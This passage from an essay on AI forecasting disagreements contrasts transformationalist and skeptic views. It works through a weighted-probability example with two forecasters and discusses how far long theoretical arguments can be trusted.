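All these methods assume that some premise divides the forecasters. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, offer a rival account. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their philosophical views of history and technological change. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and then divide each camp by its tolerance for epistemic risk, which is roughly the risk of being wrong when one believes more than the evidence can establish:

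- Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider a radical transformation inevitable.
- Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, consider it likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.
- Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, also fit curves to long stretches of history, but expect progress to level off.
- Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such long-range predictions.

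On this account, Kurzweil and Modis disagree about which curve to use, but unlike Boden, both are willing to extend a curve far into the future. Such extrapolation can mislead sceptics too. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, but it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, at least implicitly. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could we recognise it? How far ahead can we sensibly predict technology? Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks? They hold that science can't prove an answer to any of these.

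Forecasters only need evidence that makes one answer more probable, and some exists, though perhaps neither question can be settled conclusively. The question about bottlenecks is close to asking whether the ratio r is above 1, and researchers have roughly estimated r from data. We can avoid part of the dispute about intelligence by asking what machines can do instead of whether they are genuinely intelligent.

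The question about time frames fits their account best, because two people can know the same facts and arguments and still disagree about whether to put any trust in a forecast for 2040.

Suppose a long argument about self-improving AI leads to a probability of 0.7 for superintelligence by 2040, and the history of similar predictions suggests 0.1. Ana gives the argument a weight of 0.8 and the history 0.2, while Ben gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

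- Ana: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58
- Ben: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

The probabilities are the same as before, but Ana and Ben now disagree for a different reason. They may agree about every event before 2030. Their forecasts alone don't reveal that they would have to discuss how reliable long arguments about the future are. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't include a separate one for such a disagreement. The models labelled a few clashes as disputes about whether a probability estimate was valid, and the researchers counted these as evaluative.

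The adversarial collaboration gives this account some support. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help to forecast the future. But both groups gave probabilities for 2100 and even for the next thousand years, so both were willing to make long-range forecasts.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented, while the sceptics can point to history. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that an argument probably isn't good enough if it doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

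A third reader suggested checking whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If Ana accepts a six-step argument about AI but rejects equally good ones about economics or war, her general attitude to long arguments can't explain her forecast. She must have a particular reason for trusting this one, and Ben can ask her what it is.

The institute also wants to study whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more accurately. Most of its questions will resolve by 2030, which should show which group predicted the near future better. But the result may not help much with the longer-term forecasts. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years and still disagreed about extinction.
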